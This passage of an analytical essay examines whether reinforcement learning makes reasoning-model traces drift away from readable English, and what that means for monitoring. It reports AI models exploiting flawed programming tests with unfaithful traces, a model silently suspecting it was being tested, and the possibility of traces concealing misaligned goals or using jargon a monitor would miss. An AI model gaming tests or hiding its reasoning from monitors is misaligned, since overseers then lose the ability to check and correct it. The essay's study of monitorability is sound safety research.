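This is an anecdote that nobody can check without the logs. The model probably had to fill space and found filler that did no harm, as the discussion also suggests. Yu and colleagues saw something similar when traces decayed into vague text on tasks that didn't need them. But in the forecasting run, the penalty meant that filler directly raised the model's reward, which wouldn't happen if only right answers were rewarded.

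### Whether longer training would give it a use

The SPAR team thought that a model might learn to use its nonsense tokens over a longer run. Another commenter expected this by default. They argued that because the gibberish is already in the trace, using it at least sometimes should earn more reward than never using it.

The commenter also predicted that experiments along the way would give different results. In some, the model would ignore the gibberish. In others, the gibberish would depend on the context, but plain words could replace it without loss. In a third group, removing the gibberish would lower performance. These results would seem to conflict, but they could be stages of one process.

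The argument assumes that using the tokens would bring extra reward, but it wouldn't if the trace already had the same information in English. The prediction is also hard to refute, because any run in which the model ignores its gibberish could be dismissed as too short. A fairer test would repeat the deletion test at regular intervals during one long run. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

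In the closest test so far, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*) trained Qwen3-235B to multiply four-digit numbers, letting it write filler freely during 114 steps of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy without filler rose from 42.0% to 66.5%.

Training did not teach the model to benefit from filler. In a later test with 10,000 samples, it got 73.19% right without filler, 73.62% with random numbers placed before the answer, and 73.30% with random numbers it generated itself. Both differences from the score without filler are well within chance. The dummy text "lorem ipsum" raised accuracy by 3.5 points before training but lowered it by 1.6 points afterwards.

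This counts against the idea that reward readily turns filler into useful computation, at least in a short run on one task. It is weaker evidence about a private language, because the researchers chose to allow filler, the task didn't need a private language, and they didn't test gibberish that a model had made a habit of on its own.

### Thirty runs with a comparison group

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, compare outcome-based reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They define language drift as the KL divergence between how people would write a trace and answer and how the model writes them. They prove that drift has an upper limit under supervised fine-tuning but none under outcome rewards, as long as each version of the model earns at least as much reward as the one before.

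The proof uses a hypothetical model that moves step by step towards writing the least human trace possible, followed by the right answer. The reward never falls, so the definition allows this, but the proof doesn't show that a training algorithm would produce such a model.

They also prove that limiting drift always limits the reward. This result depends on including answers in the definition of drift, so it doesn't show that readable traces must reduce accuracy. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift, even if its reasoning is in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift could be entirely in the answers, but they argue that on problems people can't solve, a right answer after a typical human trace would mean that the trace had changed its meaning. But the model could write a correct argument that people rarely think of and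 can still read.

Their experiment tests drift more directly. They trained three small models on GSM8K by both methods, with five random seeds each, for 30 runs. To measure legibility, they cut each trace off at various points and asked three other models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. They then repeated the test with sister runs as readers, meaning the same model trained by the same method with different seeds.

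The last two columns compare versions with similar accuracy. A negative number means that the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning:

| Model | Best accuracy, reinforcement learning | Best accuracy, fine-tuning | Legibility to other models | Legibility to sister runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
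| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer, while Llama and Gemma could solve very few. Sullivan and Koller therefore propose that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. But they tested only three models on one dataset, and only Qwen didn't drift, so some other difference between Qwen and the other two could equally explain the pattern.

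The comparison also doesn't show whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning changed how legible the traces were. Fine-tuning taught the models to copy solutions written for people, so it may have made their traces clearer, and reinforcement learning may not have made them any less clear. The legibility test also gives a low score to a wordy trace that reaches its key calculation late, even if every sentence is clear.

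The sister-run results suggest that Llama and Gemma each drifted in different directions with different seeds, whereas the SPAR runs shared tokens. Both findings can be true, because a shared starting model may make certain stray tokens likely in every run at high temperature, while habits of phrasing develop separately.

The drift was mild, and Sullivan and Koller say it doesn't approach the illegibility of some leading models. In a question about a $100 dog-grooming bill, a Llama model calls the amount the cost of the dog. In another, it subtracts 2 from 25 but writes "2 - 25 = 23". Both final answers are right, and a reader can see what the model meant.

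Sullivan and Koller also tested whether the models used their traces, by swapping each one for a trace of similar length from another problem. In the reinforcement learning runs, the probability of the model's original answer fell by around 0.6 for Llama, 0.4 for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen, so the answers depended on the traces. But the swap changed the numbers along with the wording, so it can't show whether the odd phrasing itself contributed to the answers.

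## 2026: the dispute over whether drift is the default

Small models drifted in some of these training runs but not in others, which leaves open what a large model does when its developer rewards right answers and ignores the wording of the trace. By April 2026, three people had argued about this at length in the comments under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post by 1a3orn. Bronson Schoen, who worked on the o3 analyses, expects words to change meaning unless something prevents it. nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think the result depends on the details of training and that OpenAI's models are unusual.

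The dispute remained unresolved, partly because developers rarely disclose what else shapes their models' traces. Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted that they sometimes exposed the traces by mistake to the programs scoring rollouts. Readable traces from their models may therefore not show what outcome rewards do alone.

### Shorthand that saves no tokens

1a3orn's post is about DeepSeek V3.2, an open model trained with a length penalty and a reward for staying in one language. 1a3orn gave it puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Its traces got terser as they went on. The model dropped words like "is" and the spaces after commas, shortened the animals' names, and occasionally wrote a Chinese word, such as the one for "at least". These changes could easily be taken for the beginnings of a compressed private language.

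The abbreviations mostly don't save tokens, though, as a compressed language should. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat" and "Ct" are both one. When 1a3orn wrote out a 92-token passage of this shorthand in full, it came to 89 tokens. 1a3orn concludes that the model is imitating the hurried notes people write, which save keystrokes.

A spelling mistake also supports this view. In a trace another LessWrong user found, a Chinese phrase meaning "also don't know" ends in the wrong character, which is pronounced the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human text.

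This is good evidence about where the shorthand came from, although the token count covers only one passage. It is weaker evidence about why the shorthand survived training. Dropping "is" does save a token, so the length penalty may have favoured the whole note-taking style, including its useless abbreviations. Human shorthand can also be hard to read. One commenter compared o3's traces from before safety training to private notes in a shorthand that has evolved over the years and nobody else could follow.

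The post also doesn't address drift that makes a language neither better nor worse. When a commenter brought up o3's "disclaim" loops, 1a3orn acknowledged that such drift was a separate possibility, one that seemed unlikely but that the post hadn't argued against.

### What each side expects

Schoen expects at least semantic drift, and also some compression because developers commonly penalise length. He does not predict an alien language or endless loops. His best evidence is that words like "watchers" became more common in o3's traces, and were used differently, before any safety training. He also notes that DeepSeek found R1-Zero's traces messy and that Meta saw gibberish return during training, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. Even without this evidence, he would expect drift, since private notes and the languages of isolated communities drift too.

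nostalgebraist relies on the range of models that haven't become strange. In nostalgebraist's experience, traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, StepFun, MiMo and LongCat are all much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. If a developer only had to neglect the traces to get something like o3's, another company should have done so by now. DeepSeek more or less tried this with R1-Zero, and nostalgebraist recalls its traces as much more readable than o3's.

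nostalgebraist doesn't claim that models write polished English by default. The claim is that, at current levels of capability, the reward doesn't push legibility strongly in either direction, so the starting model and the messy details of training decide it. 1a3orn agrees, and emphasises midtraining, a stage of further training on selected text that developers may alternate with reinforcement learning. The traces they select for that stage will influence how later models write.

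The policy-gradient algebra partly supports each side. It implies no general pressure away from English, but it also implies that the reward won't restore a word's original meaning once that meaning has harmlessly drifted.

### How many independent cases there are

1a3orn counts only two independent pieces of evidence for traces that look like a new language, Jose's paper and OpenAI's family of models. 1a3orn had read hundreds of traces from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Ling and other models without finding anything like Jose's examples, and nostalgebraist's rerun of the R1 experiment soon weakened the paper's evidence further. 1a3orn thinks GPT-5 and its successors probably learned from o3's traces, and so counts the OpenAI models only once.

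Schoen replied that nobody was arguing for a new language. 1a3orn had granted that a model might give a word like "watchers" a slightly more formal meaning, but thought bored nine-year-olds could invent more than that in five minutes. Schoen answered that this badly understates what happened to several of o3's terms, of which "Redwood" is probably his best example.

1a3orn is right that a little jargon is far from a private working language. A few dozen words with stretched meanings in otherwise English sentences can't carry a long hidden argument, and a reader can learn them. But Schoen is also right that monitoring can suffer well before a private language develops. A monitor looking for signs that a model is thinking about its grader could miss the word "scoreboard".

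1a3orn had also suspected that the published o3 extracts were rare oddities, roughly one in a thousand. Another commenter pointed to the word counts, and Schoen noted that his paper almost always pairs chosen examples with randomly selected ones. 1a3orn conceded that the strange words are very common, but still thought that the extracts people see are a selected sample.

### Whether any trace could count against drift

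nostalgebraist eventually asked Schoen what his view rules out. An illegible trace supports it, while a legible one doesn't count against it, because the developer might have trained the traces to be readable. nostalgebraist complained that Schoen had treated R1 both ways, first as an example of illegibility and then, when others found it readable, as a model that DeepSeek had cleaned up. OpenAI's fine-tuning of o3, one of the few interventions on traces that outsiders know much about, had apparently made the traces worse. If the evidence is too confounded to count for either side, nostalgebraist argued, both should stop using it.

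Schoen thought this confused several kinds of pressure. Fine-tuning on example traces seems to have increased o3's loops, but that doesn't show what happens when a grader that favors helpful, harmless text scores the traces during reinforcement learning. He saw no contradiction about R1 either, since DeepSeek could have reduced R1-Zero's problem without eliminating it. But his evidence that some of the problem remained in R1 came from Jose's paper, and nostalgebraist pointed out that R1-Zero had scored only slightly worse than R1 there, which would be odd if DeepSeek's measures had made much difference.

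Schoen also asked in return what 1a3orn would expect to see if 1a3orn were wrong. The question was fair, because someone who blames strange traces on faulty training can explain every new case as another developer's mistake. By then Schoen and nostalgebraist both thought the exchange was no longer worth the effort.

The objection to Schoen's view is strong when the evidence is finished models with secret training, but much weaker for training runs that researchers can watch. If drift is the default, word use should shift in most runs that reward only outcomes, whatever model they start from. In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, two of the three small models became harder to follow than their fine-tuned counterparts and the third didn't, which fits nostalgebraist's view at least as well as Schoen's. A developer could test this properly by training two copies of a large model, one with pressure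 on its traces and one without, and comparing how their vocabularies change.

### Claude and the graders that saw its traces

For a while, Claude looked like a good counterexample to drift. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* had found Claude's traces more legible than those of the other reasoning models. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a note to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought.

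As nostalgebraist understood Anthropic's statements, the company had directly supervised the traces of earlier models during reinforcement learning but stopped with the 4.5 generation, whose training began with imitating the earlier models' traces. If reinforcement learning makes traces less legible whenever nothing penalises illegibility, the newer models should have been less legible than the older ones. nostalgebraist saw no sign of this, and took that as evidence that starting with readable traces can be enough to keep them readable.

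Schoen had long suspected that something was still putting pressure on Claude's traces. He would expect a length penalty to cause at least mild compression, such as "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining", but the traces seemed to lack even that. He also quoted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had at first disagreed with him but now guessed that every Claude model had effectively received significant training on its traces, partly because each generation could learn from the traces of earlier ones.

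Anthropic's disclosures partly supported Schoen. During reinforcement learning, developers often use another language model as a grader, which scores each rollout, and that score feeds into the reward. The trace can't directly affect the score if the grader sees only the answer. But if the grader sees the trace by mistake, the trace may lower the score, and therefore the reward, even if nobody told the grader to judge the trace.

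On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model more capable than Opus 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the error that Anthropic reported there, along with two earlier incidents. In the earliest, graders saw the traces of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't settled whether it wanted to avoid this. The table adds two later disclosures:

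| Model | Share of reinforcement learning rollouts in which the trace was exposed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first error | under 0.01%, near the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | at least 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |

The error behind the 8% figure also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The 2.7% figure comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which, according to Webull, also sets a target of below 0.1%.

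These figures measure exposure, and the effect on the traces could be much smaller or larger. AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* recounts that Anthropic was unsure how large the effect was for Mythos Preview, but acknowledged that the exposure might have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely and keep secrets. A reader of Redwood's article noted that the error was confined to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. That suggests a natural experiment in which someone with access to the traces compares those from the affected tasks with those from ordinary programming, where the error didn't occur.

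Redwood thinks the larger error would have been easy to catch. If 8% of rollouts expose the trace, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of containing at least one of them. At 0.01%, the chance is about 1%. An automatic test could find rarer cases by altering only the trace and checking whether the reward changes.

### OpenAI's study of its own mistake

Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' traces free of this pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect it, scanned its past training runs, and found that graders had seen traces in its runs too. It studied the consequences and shared a draft with outside researchers. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two main lines of evidence that the mistake did little harm.

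First, OpenAI compared graders that could see the trace with graders that couldn't. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the trace and had slightly different instructions, so seeing it had no easily measurable effect on the rewards. Second, the models' scores on OpenAI's tests of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

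Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. For example, two graders with different instructions might disagree on 3% of rollouts, which would hide a 1% effect of seeing the trace.

The reviewer also imagines a model that mentions a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and a grader that penalizes only those. The grader would penalize 15 rollouts in every million, or about 80 in a run the size of R1-Zero's. (The review's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its monitorability score. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the mistake suppressed evidence of this kind.

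OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model had, and the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident a trace sounds, did not change substantially. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties but thinks others could change faster, especially rare habits such as mentioning misaligned goals.

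OpenAI was testing whether the mistake had damaged monitoring, but the dispute about drift depends more on whether the mistake kept the traces readable. The same evidence suggests that it probably didn't, because a grader whose scores barely depend on the trace can't do much to keep the trace in ordinary English. If pressure explains why some later OpenAI models write more normally than o3, most of that pressure probably came from somewhere else.

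### Pressure without a grader

One possible source is spillover, in which training a model's answers also changes its traces because the same network writes both. A reward for clear, polite answers can therefore make the reasoning clearer and more polite even if no grader sees it. Greenblatt guesses that Claude's traces reveal much less of its reasoning than the traces of OpenAI's models do. He attributes this largely to training that in effect optimises the traces, but he doesn't think the accidental grading was the main cause. Claude doesn't strongly separate thinking from answering and sometimes does its thinking in the answer, which graders are meant to see.

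Spillover also makes "default" hard to define. It could mean training only on whether the answer is right, in which case no commercial model is a clean example. It could also mean what developers normally do, which includes rewarding well-written answers, and readable traces may then be the usual result. Schoen mostly means the first, while nostalgebraist's survey of models is better evidence about the second.

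Some invented numbers show how much a readable trace should count when its training is unknown. Suppose that training on outcomes alone leaves traces readable 20% of the time if Schoen is right and 80% of the time if nostalgebraist is right. With added pressure, traces are readable 95% of the time in either case. A readable model that certainly had no added pressure would then favour nostalgebraist's view by 4 to 1. If there is a 70% chance that the developer applied pressure, the chances of a readable trace are:

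- if Schoen is right: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725
- if nostalgebraist is right: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.905

The ratio is now only about 1.25 to 1. Each model with unknown training is therefore weak evidence, and Schoen goes slightly too far in saying that such models are no evidence either way. Combined evidence from eight independent developers would favour nostalgebraist's view by about 6 to 1. But the developers are unlikely to be independent, because they borrow each other's methods and can train on each other's outputs.

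### Keeping traces readable, and what it costs

The most direct way to keep reasoning readable is to reward it for being easy to check. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a weaker model, the verifier, learned to predict whether they were right. A helpful prover earned reward when the verifier accepted its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover earned it when the verifier accepted its wrong ones. The sneaky prover's solutions gave the verifier practice at catching mistakes.

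Rewarding correctness alone made the solutions harder for people to check in a limited time, while training with the game made them easier to check. The game also led to lower accuracy than training on correctness alone could reach, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. Schoen cites this work as an early sign that outcome rewards harm legibility. The work broadly supports him, but a solution can be hard to check without any of its words changing meaning.

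The method also deliberately shows the reasoning to a grader, which Anthropic and OpenAI now try to avoid. Penalising content in a trace can teach a model to leave that content out, which makes the trace less informative.

Starting with supervised training on readable traces, as DeepSeek did with R1, avoids scoring the trace during reinforcement learning. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 on o3's traces, and a commenter under *The unintelligibility is ours* wondered why it hadn't filtered out the strange ones first. The commenter suggested that perhaps it had, but that nearly all of o3's traces contained something odd, so no perfectly clean set was available. 1a3orn guessed that OpenAI had filtered them only lightly because heavier filtering seemed risky.

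Readable examples can still teach a model to leave things out. Greenblatt suspects that some examples give a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, and that a new model could learn to do the same much more widely. A commenter on Redwood's review worried that fine-tuning teaches a model to make its traces look nice, even where it would otherwise have written about misaligned goals. The commenter guessed that this matters less if fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning, but wasn't sure how much it matters in practice.

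A KL penalty can have a similar drawback. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about flaws in a programming test and asked them not to exploit the flaws, but the models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. Their traces were unfaithful when the training included a KL penalty and faithful when it did not. The penalty may discourage a model from writing down a plan to cheat, since the reference copy would rarely write one. The result suggests that text closer to the reference copy's may not be more honest, but it compares only two runs, from what the researchers call a small set of follow-up experiments.

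### Losing sight of reasoning without any gibberish

These drawbacks matter because a trace can become less useful for monitoring while remaining readable, and a check for strange words would miss the problem. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Anthropic's interpretability tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test, though its trace didn't mention this.

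One participant in a discussion titled *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* found o3's traces more reassuring than Claude's because, although they looked deranged at first, a monitor with some practice could seemingly find the information in them. It is reasonable to worry about traces that omit information, but Schoen's colleagues found that some of o3's long traces fitted several incompatible explanations of its behaviour, so practice may not be enough to interpret them.

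A model's architecture can also move reasoning out of the written trace. Commenting on a 2026 article that implied an OpenAI model runs some of its layers several times for each token, 1a3orn argued that this does not by itself ruin monitorability. Running 50 layers four times allows the same number of dependent steps as running 200 layers once. As long as the number of repetitions is limited, longer chains of reasoning still have to pass through the trace, and 1a3orn cites a senior figure at OpenAI as saying that the depth remains limited and similar to GPT-4's. If developers kept adding repetitions, the model could do more of its reasoning between one written token and the next, and the trace could lose information even if its wording stayed ordinary.

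1a3orn also mentions an OpenAI announcement that, in especially important areas, the company expects to monitor its models, including during training, using 20% as much computing power as the models themselves use. More computing power for monitoring could help with semantic drift, because a monitor that reads enough traces can learn what "scoreboard" means. It would help much less with reasoning that the model never writes down.
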